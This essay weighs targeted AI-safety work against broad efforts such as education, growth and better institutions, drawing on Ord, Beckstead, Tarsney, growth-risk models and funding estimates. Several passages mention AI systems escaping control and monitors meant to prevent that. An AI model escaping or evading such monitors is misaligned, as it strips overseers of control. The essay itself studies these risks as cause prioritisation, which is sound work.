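A harder comparison than bed nets would be a programme that improves decision-making in a government that will soon regulate AI developers. Such a programme is broad, because officials will use their better judgement on everything, but it still affects the transition to advanced AI in a few steps. The argument is therefore a good reason to care how a measure affects AI, but a weaker reason to prefer measures that affect it through only one or two paths.

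### One decisive event or several

Someone can accept that AI will dominate the future and still not know what to work on. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding points out that "a future dominated by AI" could describe worlds run by machine learning software or by emulations of human brains. He argues that people who accept this premise can reasonably take many different practical positions.

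Research aimed at the bottleneck could make one of Barnett and Scher's four outcomes less likely but another more likely. For example, a method that makes AI systems reliably obey their operators would help prevent a loss of control, but it could also help a would-be dictator, who would need such systems.

People disagree about whether to seek an indefinite international pause, have the United States race ahead of China, create a single government project, or make everything open source. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, on many of these views, and then picks those that are most neglected relative to their upside. This is sensible for a donor who is unsure which view is right, but it excludes measures that would help enormously if one contested view were true. For example, somebody who thinks catastrophe is the default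 may consider an international pause the most valuable measure.

AI may also bring several decisive events instead of one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes among them the rights of digital beings, the division of newly valuable resources in space, and whether AI improves or distorts society's collective reasoning. It argues that there is no reason to expect these to go well without preparation, and that institutions would have to deal with them much faster than they are designed to. Since all of them come from AI, the transition to advanced AI is still the bottleneck, but it has several parts. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be a decisive event outside it.

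The bottleneck argument can hold even if AI isn't the only decisive event. If AI determines only half of what matters about the future, the illustrative advantage over bed nets falls from 80 to 40, and if it determines a tenth, the advantage is still 8.

The bigger problem is that the events affect one another. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises dividing existential risk into nearly independent causes, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and then asking which is largest. War between great powers doesn't fit easily into such a list, because it could make several of the other risks more likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He thinks about a tenth of that risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another, according to the passages quoted in *Open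 questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*. That is about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the specific risks Ord examined.

These are Ord's judgements alone, and he admits that precision is impossible here. But if he is roughly right, someone who fully accepts the bottleneck argument could sensibly spend a career on relations between the United States and China, which most people would call broad work.

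### Effects that do not fade

The second argument is about how long an effect lasts. People usually can't tell whether a good deed done today will make any difference in a thousand years, and it is natural to suppose that most effects wash out. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives three conditions that make existential catastrophes an exception:

1. They could happen in our own time.
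2. If one happened, it would rule out any later recovery.
3. People could prevent it by concerted action.

The first and third conditions mean that people alive today can do something. The second means that the result lasts, because everything humanity later achieves depends on having avoided a catastrophe.

Ord works out how much this could be worth by drawing humanity's future as a curve. The height of the curve at any moment is the value of what is happening, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. That value is V = v̄τ, where v̄ is the average value per year and τ is the number of years. If a year is now worth v₀, the present century is worth about 100v₀, and the future is worth (v̄/v₀) × (τ/100) centuries like this one.

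Ord notes that a typical species lasts roughly a million years. If humanity lasts another million years, and those years are on average as good as today's, the future is worth 10,000 centuries like this one. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a thousand is then worth ten such centuries, or a hundred if the average year is ten times better. An intervention that benefits only the people it directly helps cannot do nearly as much good.

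The calculation assumes that value can be added up over time and that a distant year counts as much as this one. Economists usually discount the future, but Ord thinks their main reasons don't apply here. One reason is that people will get less out of an extra dollar when they are richer, but the curve already measures value instead of money. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit.

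A more serious difficulty is that surviving one danger doesn't guarantee surviving the next. If the risk of extinction after the transition to AI is 1 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries, and the one-in-a-thousand reduction is worth about ten years at the present level of value instead of a thousand. At 10 per cent per century, it is worth about one year. Ord first asks what a measure is worth in a particular outcome, then accounts for this risk in a later step, where it can vary over time and depend on what people do.

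The persistence argument depends on the danger falling sharply at some point. People who find it convincing often expect advanced AI to cause this fall, since a superintelligence that shared human aims could help guard against later threats. But AI might instead increase the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must decide whether to accept transformative AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) If all the extinction risk comes at the moment AI takes over, the planner accepts AI only when that risk is below 0.28 per cent. If AI brings a continuing risk that grows as people get richer, the planner never accepts it. If the risk does continue in this way, work that gets humanity safely through the first few years achieves much less than it seems to.

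The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale. A monitor that stops one AI system from escaping has a permanent effect only if the next system doesn't escape either. If a rival company trains that system six months later without a monitor, the first company has gained only six months.

Ord's third condition is also harder to meet for AI than for some other dangers. Nobody has shown that concerted action would make superintelligence safe, and the word "concerted" suggests that a single donor acting alone can't make it safe.

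The persistence argument is a reason to prevent catastrophes by whatever method works best. Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, is neutral between broad and targeted methods. To justify targeted work with this argument, a donor also needs a reason to think that such work prevents more catastrophes than broad work for the same money.

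### Survival and the quality of the future

Events other than catastrophes might also have permanent effects. Ord mentions that humanity's values could get locked in, in which case improving them beforehand could give people better values for millions of years. More generally, society may have several stable long-run states, and early actions may decide which one it ends up in. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) uses possibilities like these to challenge a sole focus on survival, since humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a future much worse than it might have been.

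Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and that if it survives, its future will on average be 20 per cent as good as the best it could achieve. If the best future is worth 100, the expected value is 18. Eliminating the risk raises it to 20. Leaving the risk unchanged and raising the average quality from 20 to 30 per cent brings it to 27. With these illustrative numbers, a modest improvement in quality adds more than four times as much expected value as eliminating the risk.

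Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. A world stuck for ever at 20 per cent already counts, because it has lost most of humanity's potential. The challenge therefore applies mainly to people who talk about existential risk but only work on extinction. It also applies to losses that fall outside the definition. Nobody would call a future worth 80 a catastrophe, but the missing 20 points are a bigger loss than the 10 per cent risk in the example.

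It is easy to imagine how a flaw might last. A constitution could favour some groups and require such a large majority to amend it that reformers never succeed. Or the first people to divide up the resources of space might allocate them by wealth, leaving a small share for those who would use them best.

Survival is nearly all that matters if most civilisations that survive eventually converge on something close to the best possible future. They might, since later generations will know more and could fix whatever they find wrong. But people only fix what they see as a problem, and a change in values can stop them from seeing it. Nobody has observed a civilisation over a million years, so there is little basis for being very confident of convergence. Without that confidence, improving the future beyond ensuring survival could still add a good deal of value.

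Some people think this favours broad work. The framers of the United States Constitution could see that their decisions might last, but it would have been hard to predict which clauses would matter most. When people are bad at predicting something, their plans should rely less on predictions of it, which is a reason to support education and better politics. But if values and institutions lock in during the transition to AI, the bottleneck argument applies to the quality of the future as well as to survival. For example, a lawyer drafting rules on the rights of digital beings would be doing targeted work on quality.

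### Ord's funding comparison

The third argument is that few people do targeted work, so an extra person or dollar achieves more there. According to the EA Forum's summary of *The Precipice*, Ord argued that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He concluded that this gap is so large that people should favour targeted work even if they reasonably disagree about the merits of the two approaches.

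80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* offers a plausible explanation for this gap, suggesting that society neglects future people because they can't vote or buy things. Parents vote for better schools, but the people who would benefit most from avoiding extinction don't exist yet.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which spending is counted on each side. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million. If education is the only broad work counted, and the world spends an illustrative $5 trillion a year on it, the ratio of broad spending to AI safety spending is more than 500,000 to 1. Including narrow work on other dangers, such as pandemics, would bring the ratio down towards Ord's figure.

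Spending on AI safety has grown enormously since then. Some of the largest sums in the *AI safety funder bulletin* are these, with a figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | More than $60 million | About $354 million (projection) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No figure | $100 million (planned) |
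| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million, some 86% of it for AI | $20–40 million (planned) |

The 2026 column adds up to between $474 million and $494 million, but this total is shaky. Longview's running count of the money it has directed rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the projection doubles that increase, which a few unusually large grants could have produced. Longview also advises other donors, so some money may be counted twice, and not all the planned giving is necessarily for AI. But the total leaves out Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and everything that governments and AI companies spend on safety.

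If $480 million is roughly right, the illustrative ratio of education spending to this funding has fallen to about 10,000 to 1. The ratio is still very large, despite falling perhaps fiftyfold in nine years. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that funding for AI governance rose 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, but only from $0.4 million to $18.4 million.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also finds, by a different method, that spending on AI safety is far too low. It puts this spending at close to zero per cent of world output and estimates how much the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. Even with probabilities as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which are at the very bottom of the range of expert opinion, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year.

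But the planner chooses between a risky AI transition and one in which spending has made a good outcome certain, and no real spending option offers that certainty. The result shows that safety would be worth a huge amount if money could buy it, but it doesn't show how much safety an additional million dollars would buy.

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* raises another objection to comparing totals. Two projects on pandemic preparedness may each cost $1 million and differ greatly in what they achieve, yet both make the problem look less neglected by the same amount. This applies even more strongly to broad work. Most of the $5 trillion spent on education pays for children to learn to read and do arithmetic, and very little of it trains the officials who will have to deal with an AI emergency. A donor who funds that training is adding to a much smaller pool of money. Ord's ratio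 is therefore good evidence against giving more to education in general, but a carefully chosen broad project may be just as neglected as AI safety research.

### Whether the best targeted work already has money

Another worry is that, as budgets grow, other donors may already be funding the most useful targeted projects. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces that the AI safety research organisation will use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to open a technical governance division. A later donor can't expect a gift to do as much, because FAR.AI would have to find still more good researchers while training its new hires.

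Companies pay for some safety work too, once it makes their products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic but no longer needs charitable funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice across the industry.

Work that no company can sell is more likely to remain neglected. In the same history of the field, the share of events concerned with foundations and strategy falls from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while the share concerned with technical safety rises to about 60 per cent. This suggests that new donors have mostly funded other work, but it doesn't prove that strategy is short of money, because a smaller share of a fast-growing field can still be a larger amount.

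Much more money may be coming. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37–100 billion of giving a year across all causes. Only part of this will reach AI safety, because donors must be able to sell their assets and must decide how fast to give and to which causes. But even 1 per cent of that giving would be $370 million to $1 billion a year, enough to roughly double or triple the 2026 total above. PierreChuzeville also asks how much of the money the field could use effectively, and good projects and experienced staff may well run out before the money does.

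This weakens the neglect argument for a donor. In 2017, $1 million would have been a ninth of all spending on AI safety, but in 2026 it is about a five-hundredth of the rough total. If the best project would have found another funder anyway, the donor's gift mainly frees that funder to pay for the next-best project, and the gift's effect is whatever that project achieves.

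## The case for improving society's general capacities

If other funders already pay for the best safety projects, a donor could instead try to improve society in general, so that the people who have to deal with advanced AI are wiser, better governed or richer. *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) describes this as a choice between working on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones. People who prefer to improve general capacity mostly argue from history.

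### People far from the problem

In his dissertation, Beckstead imagines somebody in 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. He knows almost nothing about telephones, so trying to design one would waste his time. He would do better to become a teacher, or to fight the political and religious threats to science. Beckstead gives three conditions for this advice to be right. Future people must want fast communication if it is possible, they must be much better at achieving it, and people in 1500 must have no effective way to work on it directly.

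Beckstead gave this advice while asking whether people who think that any chance of infinite value outweighs every finite good would have to behave strangely. He thought they would mostly do ordinary useful things, because later generations would be better placed to find infinite value if it existed. He wasn't writing about AI, and whether the advice applies to it depends on whether the three conditions hold there.

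Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an altruist in 1800 who doesn't know most of modern economics, biology or computer science. If he tried to guess which specific problem would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly be wrong, but he might guess that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and cooperative institutions would be important. Tomasik calls promoting these things punting the hard questions to people who will be better equipped to answer them. Socrates could not find out whether the Higgs boson exists, but he could encourage people to think, and that eventually helped later generations answer such questions.

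The EA Forum also quotes a version by the essayist Gwern Branwen. An Englishman in 1500 worries that humanity might be destroyed, so he spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse, which helps nobody. If he had worked, invested or made scientific discoveries, he would have contributed slightly to the growth that later produced vaccines, rockets and enough wealth to pay for reducing existential risk.

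Tomasik and Branwen both start from the premise that people far from a problem can't see its details but can strengthen those who will face it. The two disagree about what to strengthen. Branwen recommends growth and science, while Tomasik deliberately leaves growth and technology off his list because people with quite different values worry that faster technology may do harm. He also warns that future people may be very capable but not care about what matters to us, so he would rather promote wisdom than intelligence.

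These stories benefit from hindsight. Branwen's Englishman chose his cause because of a false belief, but false beliefs can ruin broad programmes too. Many people in 1500 would have said that suppressing heresy was the best way to improve society in general. The altruist in 1800 also had some excellent specific causes to choose from, such as campaigning against the slave trade, which Britain abolished in 1807, or helping to spread Edward Jenner's new smallpox vaccine.

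### How far the dangers are visible now

Ord replies, according to the EA Forum's summary of *The Precipice*, that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead because most existential risk today comes from technologies that people have developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. People can now work on those technologies, which nobody could in 1500, so targeted work should achieve much more than it would have then.

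Intellectual history supports him. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Tom Moynihan explained that until the eighteenth century almost everyone, including early atheists, could not imagine nature wiping out humanity. An altruist in 1500 therefore lacked the idea of natural extinction, and the technologies that now threaten humanity did not yet exist.

Ord is right that the failures of 1500 don't show that targeted work would fail today. But people can see a danger long before they know what to do about it. Researchers can describe how an AI system might escape control without knowing how the first system capable of it will work. There may also be dangers nobody has thought of yet. In 1973, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and whether his own generation could foresee the technology of the next century.

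Beckstead's second condition, that later people will be much better at solving the problem, is only weakly met for AI if it arrives soon, because many of the people who will face it are already adults. His third condition is doubtful too, since researchers can already test AI systems and governments can already regulate their developers. Tomasik limited his claim to guesses about problems more than a few decades away, and accepted that a reasonably precise guess would give high leverage. So the historical argument is weak against targeted work on AI systems that people expect within twenty years. It is stronger against targeted work on later problems, such as disputes over space or the rights of digital beings, because nobody yet knows much about the details.

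### Changes that nobody can foresee

Beckstead has another reason for broad work, which applies even if one accepts Ord's reply. He thinks it makes sense to list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one, but that this doesn't work for smaller trajectory changes, because there are too many possibilities and nobody can tell in advance which will matter. For example, no one could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life.

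He compares trajectory changes with what social scientists call path dependence, where something could easily have been arranged differently at first but is now hard to change. People still type on QWERTY keyboards largely because the layout suited early typewriters and many typists learned it. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that path dependence occurs throughout politics, where small or accidental events can have large effects that are almost impossible to reverse.

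If many lasting changes start this way, a funder can't pick them out beforehand and can only try to improve the people and institutions that will produce them. Beckstead suggests improving education, children's moral upbringing, science, the political system and humanitarian values.

This argument also assumes that the unplanned effects of people's actions tend to be better when those people are better educated or better governed. That is plausible for humanitarian values, since people who care about strangers will probably treat them better in unforeseen situations. It is less obvious for science. German universities trained the chemist Fritz Haber, who helped make synthetic fertiliser possible but also pioneered the use of poison gas in war.

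The argument doesn't support every good cause, either. Beckstead suggests looking for causes whose benefits to the far future are large compared with their immediate benefits. As toy examples, he contrasts hospice care, which helps people now but probably has few ripple effects, with improving people's computers. He also decided that the relative importance of reducing suffering in factory farms was much lower than he had thought, because he believed it did very little to shape the far future. Someone who thinks that better treatment of animals would permanently widen people's moral concern could accept his method and rank the cause much higher.

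### Whether people can make the future better on purpose

In March 2025 the EA Forum held a debate about whether to put more effort into reducing existential risk or into improving the futures in which humanity survives. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that extra effort would achieve much less if spent on improving those futures. People know the likely sources of existential risk and at least some ways to reduce them, but they have no similar knowledge of how to make a surviving civilisation better over many centuries. He thinks most attempts would help in some futures and do harm in others.

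This is close to Beckstead's view of small trajectory changes, but Beckstead recommends education and better values because the details are unpredictable, whereas Davidmanheim recommends preventing extinction because it is the exception to that unpredictability. Davidmanheim has a point, because making a measure more indirect doesn't make it beneficial if it could easily be harmful.

Nick Laing mostly agreed, and gave historical examples of what had worked, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, nuclear treaties and free HIV treatment. Most of these campaigns improved the future by changing particular laws and customs of their time. Free markets and most scientific advances also improved the future, but not because anyone had planned it. A list of successes can't show how often such campaigns fail, and the participants accepted that it is very hard to know what would have happened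 without the protests. Still, these examples support specific campaigns over attempts to raise a society's general capacity.

Others thought AI could make the future easier to influence. One commenter, tylermjohn, argued that people could build powerful AI agents with well-understood goals that don't drift, and that such agents could determine what happens for a very long time. Derek Shiller argued more generally that technology may help people design institutions that keep the same goals. He said earlier attempts to shape the distant future failed partly because people gradually changed their goals and outside events intervened. Davidmanheim replied that giving powerful agents the right goals is the alignment problem, which most people already consider closely related to preventing existential risk. He added that powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly bring about a terrible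 outcome.

Maxime Riché pointed out that people who want better futures often consider alignment and AI governance among the best ways to get them. The two sides may therefore be recommending some of the same projects, and classifying a project differently doesn't make it more tractable.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also relies on the possibility of lock-in this century, but the proposals that follow tend to be specific. *How to make the future better*, for example, considers delaying widespread settlement of space so that one country or company can't turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance. The best answers to Davidmanheim therefore support targeted work on the quality of the future much more than they support general education or better government.

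### What faster growth is worth

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) considers faster economic growth, better moral values and better institutions as possible ways to improve the far future. Growth is the easiest to examine because economists can measure it and model its effects.

Improving society's general capacities seems to have had impressive effects in the past. A 2018 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium argues that the main benefit of saving a life has historically been its contribution to growth, because larger populations produced more of the innovations that led to the modern world. If this were still true over the long run, almost anything that made people healthier or more productive would be an excellent broad intervention.

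Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that faster progress matters little in the long run because growth must eventually level off. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If humanity survives for a million years, growth will therefore have to slow almost to nothing quite early in that time. After that, a civilisation that grew quickly and one that grew slowly will be about equally rich.

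Ord calls bringing everything forward in time an "advancement" and gives a formula for the small gain from it. If something outside human control, such as an asteroid, fixes the date when humanity ends, then moving the future forward by a short time δt gains about (v_τ − v₀)δt, where v₀ is the value of a year now and v_τ is the value of a year at the end. The formula doesn't include the length of the future, so an advancement is worth no more if humanity lasts a billion years than if it lasts a million, unless v_τ is higher.

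Suppose the value of a year is 1 unit now, soon rises to 10, and stays there for a million years. Moving everything forward by one year adds 9 units to a future worth about 10 million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would add about as much. Ord thinks that advancing everything by a year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, which makes the gain very small for the effort.

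If humanity ends because of something it invents, the advancement also makes the end come earlier, causing a loss of about v₀δt, or 1 unit in the example.

A permanent speed-up could be worth far more than an advancement. If progress goes γ times as fast from now on and the end date stays fixed, Ord puts the gain at about (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ, where τ is the number of years left, v_τ is the value of the final year and v̄ is the average value of a year. This gain grows with the length of the future. If value rose steadily from 1 to 10 over a million years, a 1 per cent speed-up would add about 45,000 units. But if value levels off early, v_τ and v̄ are nearly equal and most of the gain disappears, so Christiano's claim about saturation matters even more for speed-ups than for advancements.

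Ord also doubts that people today can cause a lasting speed-up. If someone else would have made the same improvement later, making it now only brings it forward. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably caused an advancement rather than a lasting speed-up.

One objection is that slow growth causes a permanent loss, because the universe is expanding and each delay puts more matter out of humanity's reach. *The basic argument* accepts this but considers the loss quite small, and concludes that growth seems negligible compared with reducing existential risk.

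That would settle the matter if growth had no effect on existential risk, but Ord allows that it might have one. An advancement could be valuable if it let people skip some of the danger or brought some kinds of progress forward more than others.

### How growth could reduce existential risk

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* models how economic growth affects the risk of catastrophe. In the model, technology lets people consume more but also creates a risk of catastrophe, which they can reduce by giving up some consumption to pay for safety. As people get richer, they become more willing to pay because an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner later developed the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

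A simplified version makes the mechanism easier to see. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of output that people consume, with the rest going to safety. Consumption is then Ax. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to A^α x^β, where α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly shifting output from consumption to safety lowers it. The value of an extra dollar of consumption is proportional to (Ax)^−γ, so with a higher γ it falls faster as consumption grows.

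While people are poor, they consume everything, x stays at 1, and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, a planner acting for them starts to spend on safety, up to the point where another dollar of safety is worth exactly the consumption it costs. If the value of surviving is roughly constant by then, the yearly risk is proportional to

A^(−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)).

The risk therefore falls as technology improves if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, and technology becomes eight times as productive. The planner cuts the share that people consume to a quarter of what it was. People still consume twice as much, and the yearly risk halves.

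Over time the risk rises and then falls, in an inverted U. Faster growth gets people through the dangerous middle sooner. As in the timing model, this lowers the total risk only if the risk depends on how many years people spend in danger.

If the present risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, skipping one year of that risk is worth roughly a thousand times as much as the gain, calculated earlier, from reaching a richer future a year sooner. So if growth has much long-run value, nearly all of that value probably comes from its effect on risk.

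Even then, growth is an expensive way to reduce risk. Suppose it costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, to bring everything forward by a year. Spending $1 billion would then lower the total risk by about one in 100 million. If good scientific research were fifty times as productive, spending the same amount on it would lower the risk by about one in two million. A $1 billion targeted AI project could do better even with a modest chance of success.

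Wealth and targeted work can also complement each other. *Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (Branwen, 2014) argues for putting growth first, but its model suggests that people should gradually spend more on reducing existential risk as they get richer.

### When growth does not help

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this kind of model is the best argument that existential risk will eventually fall, but he doesn't find it convincing. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objects that in the model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. If a danger comes from inventing something, inventing things faster brings the same danger sooner.

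A commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth* illustrates this by supposing that growth stops for a thousand years. In the model, the yearly risk would stay the same, so the total risk would keep rising. The commenter expects the yearly risk to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The model's prediction fits nuclear weapons, which would remain dangerous while growth stopped. The commenter is probably closer to the truth about risks that come from training more powerful AI, since nobody would lose control of a new AI model if nobody was training one.

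Thorstad also doubts that people can always make themselves safe by working harder on safety. In the simplified version, they cannot if α is greater than β. The yearly risk then rises with technology even though the planner gives up more and more consumption.

Finally, real governments may not do what an ideal planner would. An Australian Treasury lecture on extinction risk (2026) explains why both markets and governments are likely to spend too little on safety. They neglect future people, and because safety is a global public good, each country is tempted to let others pay for it.

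Governments also take time to react. Safety rules, like the treaty in the timing model, may not arrive any sooner when technology speeds up, so faster growth could raise the risk even though people would eventually have chosen to reduce it.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* examined an earlier draft of the model and found some common objections to it weak. It also found strong objections, and concluded that the paper shouldn't change people's views much. The model does show that growth can reduce existential risk, which we would miss if we assumed that growth simply speeds everything up together. But AI is a difficult case for the model, since much of the danger may come from developing the technology quickly.

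### Growth before AI and growth from AI

Aschenbrenner's planner can reduce the risk by spending more on safety. In "The AI Dilemma", the economist Charles Jones instead asks whether to use AI at all when it could greatly increase growth but could also kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in that year, and AI would make them a thousand times richer. If every doubling of consumption were equally valuable, they would accept an extinction risk of up to about 54 per cent. With γ = 2, as in the earlier example, no amount of wealth can add more than a sixth to the value of their lives, and they would accept at most about 14 per cent. They would probably accept much less risk if they also cared about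 future generations, which this calculation leaves out.

Now suppose they had become twice as rich before AI arrived. With γ = 2, they would have less to gain from AI and more to lose, and would accept a risk of only about 7 per cent. So growth from better schools or freer trade could make people more careful about AI, even though growth from AI itself comes with the danger. This assumes that the public decides how much risk to take. A company that expects most of the profit and bears little of the harm may not become more careful when its customers become richer.

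A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), estimates how much people should be willing to pay to reduce that risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's economic output per person, or $5,000 a year if spread over twenty years. Jones also notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

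These figures give reason to doubt that growth alone will bring enough spending on safety. The United States is already rich enough to justify spending a great deal on safety by its own usual standards, yet the world spends close to nothing on AI safety as a share of its output. Making people even richer may do less to raise that spending than persuading governments to apply their existing standards to AI safety.

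### Evidence from actual programmes

A broad programme would have much better support if it had clearly changed a decision about a dangerous technology. The participants in the 2025 debate named no example of forecasting training, institutional reform or civic education doing this.

Laing's examples of nuclear treaties and the ban on poison gas in war involve dangerous technologies, but they are better evidence for targeted work because campaigners and diplomats were trying to control those particular weapons. Mo Putera, another participant in the debate, cited a literature review by the research group Social Change Lab. It found that non-violent radical protesters probably increase support for more moderate groups with the same cause. This finding concerns public support for particular causes, and a government can ignore public support.

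A government could fairly easily test whether forecasting training improves forecasts by training a randomly chosen half of the officials who assess AI systems and comparing the two groups' forecasts a year later. Showing that better forecasts led to better decisions would be much harder, because the government may make only a few important decisions about AI in that year, and the trained officials may be involved in none of them. Researchers would probably have to study those decisions one at a time, for example by asking why a minister delayed a licence and whose advice mattered. For civic education in schools, they would have to wait decades until the pupils were making such decisions.

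## The case that long-run effects cannot be compared

Even if researchers waited until those pupils were running the country, they would learn nothing about how civic education affects the world a thousand years later. Yet the arguments for both targeted and broad work place most of the value in effects that distant. Sceptics doubt that anyone can predict these effects well enough to choose between measures. Some think the effects usually fade away. Others think they outweigh everything else in only a few decisions. The most radical sceptics think nobody can tell whether a measure that affects the whole future does more good than harm.

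### Effects that fade

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how it affects the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether the importance of the future grows faster with distance in time than people's ability to influence it shrinks. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One, in the 2023 journal version, is to buy vitamin A supplements for people in poor countries, which saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. The other is to fund research on preventing pandemics that could destroy civilisation.

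Tarsney deliberately assumes that the research achieves very little. He supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

After the first thousand years, the benefit lasts until something makes it irrelevant whether the research succeeded. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to replace it. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the benefit lasts 1/r years on average.

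Suppose people never leave the solar system and each year of civilisation is worth the same amount, v. The research is then worth about pv/r, where p is the increase in the chance of survival and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion QALYs, so each year that the benefit lasts adds 0.00012 QALYs. To match the vitamin A, the benefit would have to last 83 million years on average. That requires r to be below about 0.000000012, the threshold given in the EA Forum's *Paper summary*. Tarsney considers thresholds this low extremely demanding, since new intelligent species might plausibly evolve on Earth more often than that.

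The research does much better if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they start in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and support 300 million people per star. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the later years are worth far more than the early ones. The research now wins if the rate is below about 0.000135 a year, which means that the benefit has to last only about 7,400 years on average. Here are Tarsney's results for both cases, converted into QALYs:

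| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Staying in the solar system | Settling other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 470 billion |

Tarsney is fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100 but won't commit to a figure. The result also depends heavily on p. He cites Todd's estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would make p about 10⁻⁷ for $1 million, five million times Tarsney's own figure. The benefit would then have to last only about 17 years beyond the first thousand, even if nobody ever left the solar system. So someone who rejects the research because its effects fade must also think that money does very little to reduce the risk.

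A funder who doesn't know which future to expect could average over all of them, but the huge numbers in the right-hand column would dominate the average. Tarsney tries giving space settlement only a 1 in 1,000 chance. He adds similarly small chances that nullifying events are very rare, that settlement is very fast, and that each star powers an enormous number of simulated minds. In the 2020 draft, the research then comes out at least 14 billion times better than cash transfers to the poor. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because nearly all of it may depend on a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁸ or less.

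The paper's list of conditions is its most useful part for choosing between targeted and broad work. Tarsney says that the outcome a funder aims for must be better than the alternative, and the money must make it more likely. Both the outcome and the alternative must also last once they happen, as survival and extinction do. Better institutions often fail this last condition, because a later government can abolish them or later reformers would have introduced them anyway. If one or the other happens every 50 years on average, a reform has about a 2 in a billion chance of still making a difference after a thousand years.

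This is a serious problem for broad programmes that aim at better government for its own sake, but much less so for programmes that help people get through the transition to AI. Forecasting training could wear off within twenty years and still have a permanent effect if it led a ministry to prevent a catastrophe in year ten. If advanced AI locks institutions in, reforms made just before that could last as long as humanity survives.

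### How many decisions the far future governs

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) accepts that far-future effects sometimes outweigh everything else, but thinks this is rare. He asks how often the best option has expected long-run benefits larger than the short-run effects of any available option, and gives three reasons to expect few such cases.

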